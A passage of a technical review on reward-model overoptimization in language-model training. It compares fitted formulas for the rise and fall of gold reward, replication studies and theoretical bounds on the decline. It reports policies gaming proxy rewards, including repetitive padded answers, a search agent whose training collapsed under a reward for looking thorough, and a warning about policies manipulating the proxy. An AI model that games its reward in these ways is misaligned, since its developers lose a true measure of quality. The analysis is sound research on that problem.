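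In the main charts, Lambert notes a "much harder turnover" for small proxies under reinforcement learning, while larger ones turn down later and more gently. This is consistent with β shrinking as the proxy grows. The charts omit two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters, which were barely better than chance and did not follow the trend. Gao and colleagues also saw visually similar results in WebGPT, an environment where a model answers questions by searching the web.

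### A case where extrapolation failed

Gao and colleagues also fitted the two formulas to the proxy reward. These fits had a much lower β than the fits to gold reward, and they systematically underestimated the proxy reward when extrapolated to higher KL. The measured proxy reward curved slightly at first but later seemed to grow roughly in proportion to d.

Here the formulas produced a false peak. The early bend gives a positive β, so the fitted curve must turn down, but the proxy reward did not. The researchers therefore had less confidence in these fits. They report no such systematic error for gold reward.

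A false peak is a particular risk for the best proxies, because their gold reward may bend only slightly within the measured range. For these proxies, a fitted β above zero is weak evidence that gold reward will ever fall. If a proxy's gold reward has already turned down, the peak has been measured, and only the later part of the curve depends on the formula.

### A replication with noisy labels

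Coste and colleagues used a 1.4-billion-parameter policy from Pythia, a family of openly available language models. Their proxies had 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The gold reward model had 7 billion and came from AlpacaFarm, whose developers had trained it on human preferences. In many experiments, the researchers reversed 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

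Their best-of-n runs went up to 12,500 samples for each of 1,000 prompts. Generating and scoring these responses took about 700 hours on A100 graphics processors. At the same rate, the 24 million samples per prompt needed to reach the zero crossing in the earlier example would take about 1.35 million hours.

With noisy labels, the curves followed a similar trend to those of Gao and colleagues. Without noise, Coste and colleagues found overoptimization difficult to observe at this number of samples. The two results are compatible if accurate labels move the peak towards 8.4 nats or beyond. A run that stops at 8.4 nats cannot show whether gold reward would then fall or level off.

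The proxies also varied by chance. The researchers trained five 44-million-parameter proxies on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed. The proxy with the highest validation loss showed no overoptimization, although others did. Validation loss was therefore a poor guide to where a proxy's peak lay.

The main charts show the average over the five proxies, which can hide such differences. Both formulas are linear in α and β, so the average of several quadratic curves is also a quadratic curve, and the same holds for logarithmic curves. For example, suppose two proxies have α = 0.8, but one has β = 0.2, so it peaks at 4 nats, and the other has β = 0, so it never peaks. Their average has β = 0.1 and peaks at 16 nats, so it is still rising at 8.4 nats. The formula fits this average perfectly, even though neither proxy peaks at 16 nats.

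### Long PPO runs and the measurement of KL

Coste and colleagues trained most PPO policies for 3,000 steps. Gold reward rose and then fell, and overoptimization increased as training continued. Policies trained against a single proxy began to produce long, repetitive answers. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, one such policy generated the correct name and then repeated many times that the airport was a major hub.

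Coste and colleagues usually end their charts at a KL of 150, because they considered the trend visible by then and wanted to keep the plots readable. That number may not be comparable with the KL values of other studies. KL is the average of L, the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the optimized policy to its probability under the initial policy. To reduce noise and avoid negative estimates, they averaged L²/2 instead.

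The estimate and the true KL nearly agree when the policies are close together, but not when they are far apart. The average of L² is at least the square of the average of L, so the estimate is at least KL²/2. If L refers to whole responses, an estimate of 150 means that the true KL is at most √300, or about 17.3 nats. If the researchers applied the formula to each token and added up the results, the estimate could be much closer to the true KL. Their equation does not specify which they did.

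The choice of KL estimator also changes the shape of the curve. When L varies little between responses, the square root of the estimate is roughly proportional to KL, not to d. On the square-root axis of these charts, a logarithmic curve would then cross zero at 7.39 times its peak position instead of 2.72 times. Fitting the formulas to published PPO curves therefore requires knowing which estimator was used.

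One experiment, with noisy labels and a small KL penalty, continued to 10,000 steps. It tested ensembles, which score each response with five proxies and use either the lowest score or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Gold reward under these ensembles stayed near its maximum to the end of training, the clearest case in the study of it holding steady. But a longer run does not necessarily reach a larger KL distance. Gao and colleagues found that KL can stop growing under a penalty, so this run may not show how gold reward behaves at larger distances.

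The ensembles also prevented any visible overoptimization in best-of-n. However, the measurements extend only to 8.4 nats, and a quadratic curve that peaks beyond that distance would also show no overoptimization in that range.

### Peaks read from a grid

Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts from a fixed 4-billion-parameter policy. They then computed the average gold reward for a grid of n values and took the highest average as the peak.

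The experiment varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. Each training prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of more comparisons and more varied prompts.

Peak height increased with √log M. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, √log M explained over 99% of the variance, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The results clearly rule out growth as fast as √M, but they distinguish √log M from log M much less well. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √log M increases by a factor of only 1.4 and, after the best linear rescaling, differs from log M by at most about 2% of the total rise.

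With random labels, 33.6% of which differed from the noiseless ones, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly but not significantly better than √log M. With noiseless labels, √log M fitted both larger proxies significantly better.

The grid ends at 8,192 samples, which could affect this comparison. If gold reward is still rising there, the highest measured value is lower than the true peak. On a quadratic curve, the value at 8,192 samples is 3% below the maximum if the peak is at 12 nats and 9% below if it is at 16. Shortfalls like these would be most likely for large datasets and large proxies, which tend to peak later. They would bend the plot of peak height against log M and make √log M seem to fit better than it does. The researchers do not report which peaks, if any, lie at the end of the grid.

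In an appendix, the researchers plot gold and proxy reward against n for proxies trained on 600, 4,800, 38,400 and 300,000 comparisons. Such plots are least precise at the right-hand end, because the researchers estimate gold reward at n by averaging over all subsets of n responses from the 8,192. At n = 8,192 there is only one subset, so the estimate uses a single response per prompt. At n = 4,096 it is as precise as an average of about three independent responses per prompt, and at n = 1,024, about fifteen.

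If those responses have gold rewards with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error at 8,192 samples is 1/√128, or 0.09. In the earlier best-of-n example, gold reward falls by 0.14 from its peak at 147 samples to 8,192 samples, which would be only about 1.6 standard errors of the last point. Coste and colleagues used 1,000 prompts, which would reduce the standard error to 0.03.

A slowing rise may also have a cause unrelated to proxy errors. On all four prompts Aouad and colleagues examined, the distribution of gold rewards had a longer tail on the low side. This made very good responses rarer than under a normal distribution with the same spread, so each further increase in n would raise gold reward less, even with a perfect proxy.

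The researchers repeated the analysis with exponential tilting, which approximates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Tilting gives each of the 8,192 responses a probability proportional to e raised to a multiple of its proxy reward. It cannot reach a much higher KL than best-of-n, because even putting all the probability on one response gives a KL of log 8,192, or 9.0 nats. The results show that peak height behaves similarly under both selection methods, but they include no measurements at the KL distances that PPO reaches.

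### Direct alignment and bounded win rates

Rafailov and colleagues studied three methods that train a policy directly on comparisons. All three increase the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, compared with the initial policy, but they use different loss functions. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses a logistic loss, identity preference optimization (IPO) trains toward a fixed margin, and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) stops increasing the margin once it is large enough.

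The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. For each method and size, they tried seven strengths of the constraint that keeps the policy near its starting point. GPT-4 then judged the policy's summaries against those in the dataset.

Win rates rose and then fell with KL under all three methods, DPO, IPO and SLiC. The 1-billion-parameter model showed signs of overoptimization almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or none. Under weak constraints, the policies did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. Additional runs with Gemma 2 on a dataset of conversations gave the same pattern for DPO and SLiC.

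Each fitted curve combines separate training runs with different constraints, so it describes a single relationship only if win rate depends on distance and not on how the policy reached that distance. For PPO, Gao and colleagues found that policies trained with and without a KL penalty lay on the same gold reward curve. In a reply on their forum post, they say the same happened in other environments, but not with some other training settings.

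Rafailov and colleagues fitted the logarithmic form and the quadratic in d with about the same error, so their fits do not show which one better describes the tail. The comparison also depends on whether they subtracted the initial policy's win rate before fitting, which they do not say.

Neither formula can hold for win rates far beyond the peak, because a win rate cannot fall below zero. If the initial policy wins 40% of comparisons and the best policy wins 60%, the largest possible loss is 40 points, twice the maximum gain of 20. The quadratic formula gives negative win rates beyond 2.7 times the peak distance, and the logarithmic formula does so beyond 4.3 times.

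A win rate can also level off while gold reward keeps falling. If both sides' gold rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a policy with the same average as its opponent wins 50% of comparisons, one that averages 2 below wins 7.9%, and one that averages 4 below wins 0.2%. The first 2-point fall in gold reward lowers the win rate by about 42 percentage points, and the second lowers it by 7.7.

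A win rate cannot fall below zero, even when a gold reward model replaces the judge. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter gold model and used it to compare the policy's summaries with reference summaries. The average gold scores of the same summaries would be more informative about the tail because they have no such lower limit.

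### Training past the peak

Some experiments from 2025 and 2026 continued after performance had begun to decline. They suggest that the fall can depend on more than d.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compared PPO under the usual KL penalty, at several strengths, with a method meant to keep the policy to the kinds of responses the proxy was trained on. Under the KL penalty, gold reward rose consistently only close to the initial policy, whereas the other method avoided overoptimization even at larger KL distances. One policy can therefore be past its peak while another at the same KL distance has yet to reach its own, depending on which responses each has moved towards.

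In *ARMOR* (2026), researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with reinforcement learning until just before its validation performance began to fall. Performance still declined when they continued training with a KL penalty that pulled the policy towards this best checkpoint instead of the original model.

They attribute the decline to the direction in which the penalty measures KL. A policy can drop many of the checkpoint's ways of solving a problem and concentrate on a few shortcuts while this KL stays small. If a policy drops responses that make up half of the checkpoint's probability and keeps the rest in proportion, its KL from the checkpoint is only log 2, or 0.69 nats. The forward KL, which swaps the two policies, is infinite. If the dropped half contained most of the good solutions, quality could fall sharply over a very small change in d. In the experiment, the forward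 KL rose much more than the penalized one.

Rafailov and colleagues also plotted win rates against the square root of an estimate of the forward KL and again found a rise followed by a fall. In their experiments, the peak appeared with both directions of KL.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run whose decline was not smooth. The policy was an agent that answered questions by searching, and its reward favored behavior that looked thorough and well supported. By step 1,000 the training reward was about 0.50, but exact-match accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. At step 1,302 training collapsed, with responses growing until they hit the length limit. The researchers doubled the limit, and training collapsed again at step 1,416. They concluded that the shape of the reward caused the collapses.

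Neither formula can produce a gradual decline followed by a sudden collapse, because both slopes change smoothly with distance. But the run's results are given by step rather than by KL, so a sudden jump in KL at step 1,302 could account for part of the abruptness. Gao and colleagues had warned that their trends might break if more capable policies began actively manipulating the proxy, and raised the possibility of abrupt changes in behavior.

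### Observed zero crossings

Best-of-n experiments are unlikely to contain zero crossings, because gold reward would peak early enough only with a poor proxy. Under the quadratic form, a crossing within the sampled range requires a peak by 32 samples in the longest run of Gao and colleagues, by 21 in the experiments of Coste and colleagues, and by 19 in those of Aouad and colleagues.

If a proxy is very poor, a negative measurement may not indicate a crossing. A proxy that does no better than chance selects responses at random, so its true gold reward is zero at every n. Because of measurement noise, with the standard error of 0.09 calculated above, about half of such proxies would show a negative value at 8,192 samples. To show a crossing, a measured curve must first rise clearly above zero and then fall clearly below it.

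Reinforcement learning can reach the necessary distances, but Gao and colleagues report no zero-crossing distance for any proxy.

A run that passes both its peak and a zero crossing would test both formulas. For example, a crossing at 200 nats would imply a peak at 50 nats under the quadratic form and at 27 nats under the logarithmic form. The test requires no extrapolation because both points are measured. Researchers would need to test each random seed separately, since averaging runs that peak at different KL distances can change the ratio of the crossing distance to the peak distance.

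## Limits that theory sets on how far gold reward can fall

Within the measured range, Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart, the proxy's failure on unfamiliar responses, and take the smooth decrease in β with proxy size as a sign that larger proxies are more robust. They also expect β to cause an unlimited loss in the limit of optimization, far outside that range. They cite *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), which presents a theoretical model of a proxy that omits some of the things people value. Other theoretical results limit how large the loss can be at a given distance, and several predict a different end state.

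### A limit in both directions

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, derives a limit from the tails of the reward distribution. Let r be the gold reward of a response drawn from the initial policy, with average zero. It is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if

log E[exp(tr)] ≤ t²σ²/2

for every t, positive or negative. Roughly, very good and very bad responses are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Every policy at distance d then satisfies

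−σ√2 · d ≤ R(d) ≤ σ√2 · d.

Aouad and colleagues prove the upper half, which limits gains, for normally distributed rewards. The lower half follows from applying the same argument to −r, which is sub-Gaussian with the same σ. The proof does not depend on the proxy or the training method, so the limit holds even for a policy trained to produce the worst possible answers.

Gao and colleagues scaled their gold scores to a variance of 1, which suggests σ = 1 if the scores are close to normal. The relevant σ may be smaller, because some of that variance comes from differences between prompts, and optimization changes only the responses. If half of the variance is between prompts and the scores within each prompt are normal, σ² averages 0.5 and the limit tightens from 1.41d to d.

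### Where the formulas break the limit

Both formulas eventually fall faster than in proportion to d, so both must fail somewhere. The quadratic form drops below the lower limit when α − βd < −σ√2, that is, beyond

d = (α + σ√2)/β.

The logarithmic form does so beyond

d = exp((α + σ√2)/β).

With σ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the quadratic formula reaches the limit at d = 11.1, a KL of 123 nats, where it predicts a gold reward of −15.7. Best-of-n would need about 5 × 10⁵³ samples per prompt to reach that KL. The limit therefore rules out an endless quadratic fall but hardly restricts the part of the curve that anyone could observe.

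The same is true for any coefficients. Dividing the failure distance by the peak distance α/(2β) gives 2(1 + σ√2/α), which is at least 4 because α cannot exceed σ√2. A quadratic curve therefore stays within the limit until the KL is at least 16 times its value at the peak. By then, gold reward has fallen below its starting value by at least eight times its maximum gain. The longest best-of-n run reaches 10 nats, so the curve would fail within that range only if gold reward peaked at n = 3 or earlier.

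The logarithmic form stays above the lower limit for much longer. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, it falls below the limit only at d ≈ 23,600, or about 560 million nats. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it exceeds the upper limit near the start, but even with σ² = 0.5 it does so only below 0.018 nats.

### The worst of n responses

Best-of-n always returns one of the n responses, so the gold reward of its answer can't be lower than that of the worst response. A proxy would reach this lower limit only if it ranked every set of responses in the exact reverse order of their gold rewards. The table compares the example's quadratic curve with this worst case for normally distributed gold rewards with σ = 1.

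| n | Quadratic curve | Average gold reward of the worst of n | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.31 | −0.56 | −0.62 |
| 10 | 0.67 | −1.54 | −1.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.76 | −3.24 | −3.44 |
| 60,000 | 0.53 | −4.27 | −4.47 |
| 1 trillion | −1.20 | −7.11 | −7.30 |

The lower limit is close to the true worst case, so a sharper inequality could raise it only slightly. The quadratic curve is far above both because gold reward can fall by the measured amount even if the proxy is only somewhat bad at ranking its highest-scoring responses.

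A similar argument limits how fast the curve can fall. Best-of-2n amounts to running best-of-n twice and keeping the winner with the higher proxy reward. In the worst case, the winner kept is always the one with the lower gold reward. If the winners' gold rewards on a prompt have standard deviation s, this lowers the average gold reward by at most s/√3, or 0.58s. In the example, going from 60,000 to 120,000 samples lowers gold reward by 0.05, which is possible if s is at least 0.09. The steepest fall the quadratic form reaches, β log 2 = 0.14 per doubling, requires an s of only 0.24.

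### Heavier tails allow a larger fall

If very bad responses are more common than a normal distribution allows, gold reward can fall further. Mroueh also treats sub-gamma tails, which may decay as slowly as those of an exponential distribution with scale c. The limit then becomes

|R(d)| ≤ σ√2 · d + c · KL.

The extra term arises because each additional nat of KL can lower gold reward by another c. In an exponential lower tail, responses that are worse by c are about e times rarer, and concentrating on a set of responses e times rarer takes one more nat.

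The quadratic form never loses more than β of gold reward per nat, so it stays within this limit at every distance if c is at least β. With β = 0.2 and c = 0.1, it breaks the limit at 490 nats instead of 123. The logarithmic form loses less and less per nat, and in the example even c = 0.00001 keeps it within the limit at every distance.

The lower tail matters for these limits, and evidence suggests that it is longer than the upper tail. Aouad and colleagues found this on all four prompts they examined. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) used the openly available reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 responses from the language model Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked approximately normal but were skewed toward low values. A limit based on a normal distribution may therefore understate how far gold reward can fall.

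### Where the distance axis ends

A language model with a maximum response length can produce only finitely many responses. No policy's average gold reward can be lower than the lowest gold reward among those responses. KL also cannot exceed −log p, where p is the probability the initial policy gives to its least likely response.

Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences with high reward and found one of 133 tokens with a log-probability of about −1,340 under the initial policy, or roughly 10 nats per token. A policy that always produced this sequence would have a KL of about 1,340 nats (d = 36.6), where the example's logarithmic curve is at −4.4. At the same rate per token, a response would need about 55 million tokens to reach 560 million nats, where the logarithmic form breaks the sub-Gaussian limit. Policies trained with reinforcement learning therefore stay far below that KL.

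In best-of-n, the true KL can stop growing much earlier, but the usual expression for it, log n − (n − 1)/n, doesn't show this. Mroueh proves that the expression equals the true KL if there are infinitely many possible responses, each with its own proxy reward, and the cumulative distribution of proxy rewards is continuous and strictly increasing. With finitely many responses, the expression is only an upper bound, and it keeps growing after the true KL has stopped. For example, Beirami and colleagues show that with L equally likely responses, the true KL levels off near log L once n is about L.

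However, KL can rise again after it begins to level off. Beirami and colleagues also construct a case with 200 responses, in which the three that the proxy scores highest have probabilities of 10⁻⁵, 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹. KL rises again at around n = 1,000 and n = 100,000, where the samples become likely to include a response that the proxy scores higher.

On an axis based on the expression, gold reward appears to level off during such a plateau while distance keeps growing, although the policy has actually stopped moving. The expression also places the points too far to the right, so any decline is steeper in true KL than it looks. To check for this, one can compute

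log[(1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ)/ε],

where ε is the initial policy's probability of the selected response. The average of this quantity over selected responses is another upper bound on KL. For n = 60,000 and ε = 1/10,000 it is 9.2 nats, compared with 10.0 from the usual expression. For ε = 1/1,000 it is 6.9.

As n grows, best-of-n converges on the response with the highest proxy reward for each prompt, so its gold reward approaches the average gold reward of these responses. Let F(y) be the probability that the initial policy produces a response with a proxy reward no higher than that of y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it produces one with a strictly lower proxy reward. Beirami and colleagues show that when every response has a different proxy reward, best-of-n returns y with probability F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ. For prompts with short answers, researchers could therefore list and score the possible responses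 once, then compute gold reward at every n, including its limit, without extrapolation.

### Errors unrelated to quality

Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as gold reward plus an error. They find that whether gold reward falls at all under strong optimization depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that its probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of x.

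Kwa and colleagues prove that gold reward grows without limit as the KL penalty shrinks to zero if gold reward has no upper limit and the error is light-tailed and independent of gold reward. They prove the same result for a policy that accepts only responses above a proxy threshold, under a slightly stronger condition on the error's tail.

With heavy-tailed errors, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward, almost no KL and almost no gain in gold reward. For example, if the probability that proxy reward exceeds t is t⁻³, a policy can draw a fraction 1/t of its responses from those with proxy reward above t, which raises average proxy reward by more than 1. The KL is 0.013 nats at t = 1,000 and 0.00003 at t = 1,000,000. With an exponential tail, e⁻ᵗ, the same change requires a KL of about 1 nat however large t is.

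Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that training won't necessarily find such policies just because they exist. Their result for a proxy threshold is more definite. If the error is independent of gold reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, gold reward returns to the initial policy's level as the threshold rises, because the highest proxy scores then come almost entirely from extreme errors.

Proxy error that is independent of response quality can therefore make gold reward rise and then fall, but under best-of-n it cannot push gold reward below the initial policy's level, however heavy the error's tails are. A better response needs less error to reach any given proxy score, so selecting by proxy reward favors better responses or, at worst, is neutral. A best-of-n curve that falls clearly below zero, the initial policy's level, would show that the proxy's errors depend on quality. This inference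 is weaker for reinforcement learning, because a policy can also get worse by drifting in ways unrelated to its reward.

Kwa and colleagues found no clear evidence of heavy tails in the two open reward models they tested. A policy that exploited extreme scores by using the 133-token sequence for 1% of its responses would increase KL divergence by 13.35 nats and average proxy reward by only 0.026. Kwa and colleagues therefore attribute the declines that Gao and colleagues measured to a dependence between error and quality, but note that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

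### Errors that depend on quality

Gold reward can stop growing even when the proxy's errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of gold reward. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which gold reward follows a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with variance 4 when gold reward is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The highest proxy scores come from mediocre responses with large errors. Gold reward therefore approaches a limit of 1, not 0 as the paper states, because responses at the top of that range need the least error to pass a high threshold.

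Moving the errors to bad responses makes gold reward fall. Suppose the same errors affect only responses with gold rewards between −2 and −1, which are 14% of the total, and the proxy equals the gold reward for all the others. The policy samples until a response reaches a proxy threshold.

| Proxy threshold | KL (nats) | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.74 | 1.26 |
| 1.9 | 3.33 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 5.69 | 0.53 |
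| 4 | 7.51 | −0.97 |
| 5 | 9.15 | −1.26 |
| Increasing without limit | Increasing without limit | Approaches −1 |

Gold reward peaks at a KL of about 3.3 nats and crosses zero at 6.3 nats, only 1.9 times the KL at the peak. With the quadratic form, the crossing would come at 4 times the peak's KL, and with the logarithmic form, at 7.4 times. After the crossing, gold reward settles at a fixed level below the initial policy's.

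The size of the proxy's errors also limits how far gold reward can fall. If the proxy never differs from gold reward by more than ε, best-of-n can lower average gold reward by at most 2ε, because average proxy reward cannot fall and the average error can change by at most 2ε. Mroueh uses the same step to carry limits over from proxy reward to gold reward. Gold reward can therefore fall without limit only if the proxy's errors are unbounded.

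Mroueh also derives an inequality that resembles the quadratic form. It assumes that the proxy's overestimation of gold reward, measured in a particular exponential average, is at least δ per nat of KL. The gain in gold reward from reinforcement learning is then at most

σ√2 · d − δ · KL.

The distance d is for the policy trained on the proxy, while KL is for the policy that training on gold reward would have produced. If the two distances were equal, the upper limit would be a quadratic curve with α = σ√2 and β = δ. The assumption could not then hold at every distance, because if both rewards have the same σ, the upper limit would drop below the lower limit −σ√2 · d beyond d = 2√2σ/δ. With σ = 1 and δ = 0.2, that is a KL divergence of 200 nats. The inequality might explain a quadratic decline, but it applies to reinforcement learning, for which Gao and colleagues chose the logarithmic form.

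### Proxies that omit something valuable

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the world by several attributes that people want more of. Limited resources prevent all of them from increasing at once. The proxy includes only some of the attributes, so an optimizer takes resources from the others. They prove that if this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum.

In their example, a content recommendation system affects ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, the sum of their squares can be at most 100, and the proxy includes only the first two. Suppose the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, none can be negative, and each pair changes together. As the proxy increases, utility follows the familiar rise and fall, but the loss is limited. Utility starts at 16, rises to 20 when all four attributes equal 5,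 returns to 16 when the first two reach 7, and ends at 14.1 when the last two reach zero.

Their main theorem gives conditions for larger losses. It requires that pushing any attribute far enough eventually makes the state either impossible or undesirable, as happens when returns diminish. Optimization then ends below any chosen level of utility, however low, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. But each attribute in the model has a lower bound, so the loss in any one world is finite. The loss becomes arbitrarily large only across worlds with ever lower bounds. The theorem therefore supports an unlimited loss less strongly than Gao and colleagues' description suggests.

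The model also measures optimization by time rather than KL, so it doesn't give the rate at which gold reward falls as d grows. Mroueh's inequality gives the minimum KL needed for any given loss of gold reward. With σ = 1, a gold reward of −10 requires at least 50 nats, and −100 requires at least 5,000.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a highly capable agent whose true reward always lies between −1 and 1. It compares two baselines. A policy chosen without any information does little good or harm, while an agent that skillfully pursues an arbitrary goal can do much worse. In the paper's example, a robot with random controls falls over, but a superintelligent robot pursuing a random goal might rearrange the world.

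Avoiding outcomes near the second baseline provably requires a proxy with a lot of information about the true reward. Suppose the lowest acceptable average reward is 0.5, the second baseline and its spread correspond to 0.01, and no single outcome can be reached with probability above one in a million. The proxy must then contain at least 2.3 million bits about the true reward, while each comparison label provides at most one bit. The proof assumes that rewards are independent across outcomes, although a second version lets the agent generalize within groups of similar outcomes.

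There is also a proof that even a small amount of information permits an improvement if optimization is weak enough. Together, the results describe true reward rising and then falling below its starting point. Since true reward is bounded, the total loss cannot exceed 2.

### A ceiling set by the comparison data

The theorem of Aouad and colleagues limits gains by the amount of comparison data as well as by KL. In their model, each response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward, and a fraction p of all responses are suitable for a given prompt. They prove that with M comparisons and a KL of at most K, the gain cannot exceed

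σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The second term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. The data contain no information about any other response, so its expected gold reward is the average. The best a policy can do is therefore to always choose the best suitable response in the data. With 90,000 comparisons, p = 0.01 and σ = 1, the ceiling is 3.9 at any KL above 7.5 nats.

Because normal distributions are symmetric, the same proof applied to the negative of gold reward limits the loss to the same amount, so gold reward cannot fall indefinitely in this model.

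If responses absent from the data are average in quality, a policy that moves entirely to them would return to its initial gold reward. That assumption is unlikely to hold for language models, because most strings that the initial policy almost never produces are nonsense. Moving far from familiar responses would therefore tend to lower gold reward.

### Which end states fit the measured declines

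| Model | Main assumptions | End state of gold reward | Can it end below the initial level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, light tails | Error independent of quality; no upper limit on gold reward | Unlimited gain | No |
| Kwa and colleagues, heavy tails | Error independent of quality, with a much heavier tail; selection by threshold | Initial level | No |
| Aouad and colleagues | Independent, normal gold rewards; limited comparisons | Anywhere within a fixed range | Yes |
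| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | Proxy omits valued attributes that compete for resources | Omitted attributes at their minimum | Yes |
| Marklund and colleagues | Proxy has too little information; very capable agent; bounded reward | Near the level of an arbitrary goal | Yes |

The measured declines conflict most clearly with independent, normally distributed error, under which gold reward would always rise with proxy reward. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the error has a different distribution or another kind of Goodhart effect is occurring. Heavy-tailed independent error could explain a decline in which gold reward stays above zero, but the tests on open reward models give little support for such error.

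Errors that depend on quality, including errors from omitted attributes, fit better because they can explain both a decline and a final level below the initial policy's. Wolf and colleagues' negative gold scores beyond 200 nats also support this explanation, if zero on their scale is the initial policy's average and drift was not the main cause.

This agrees with Gao and colleagues' interpretation of β as a failure on unfamiliar responses, but it does not support the idea that gold reward can fall without limit. None of these models predicts the quadratic or the logarithmic tail. Telling their end states apart would require running an experiment until gold reward stopped changing, then checking whether it had settled at its initial level or below it.
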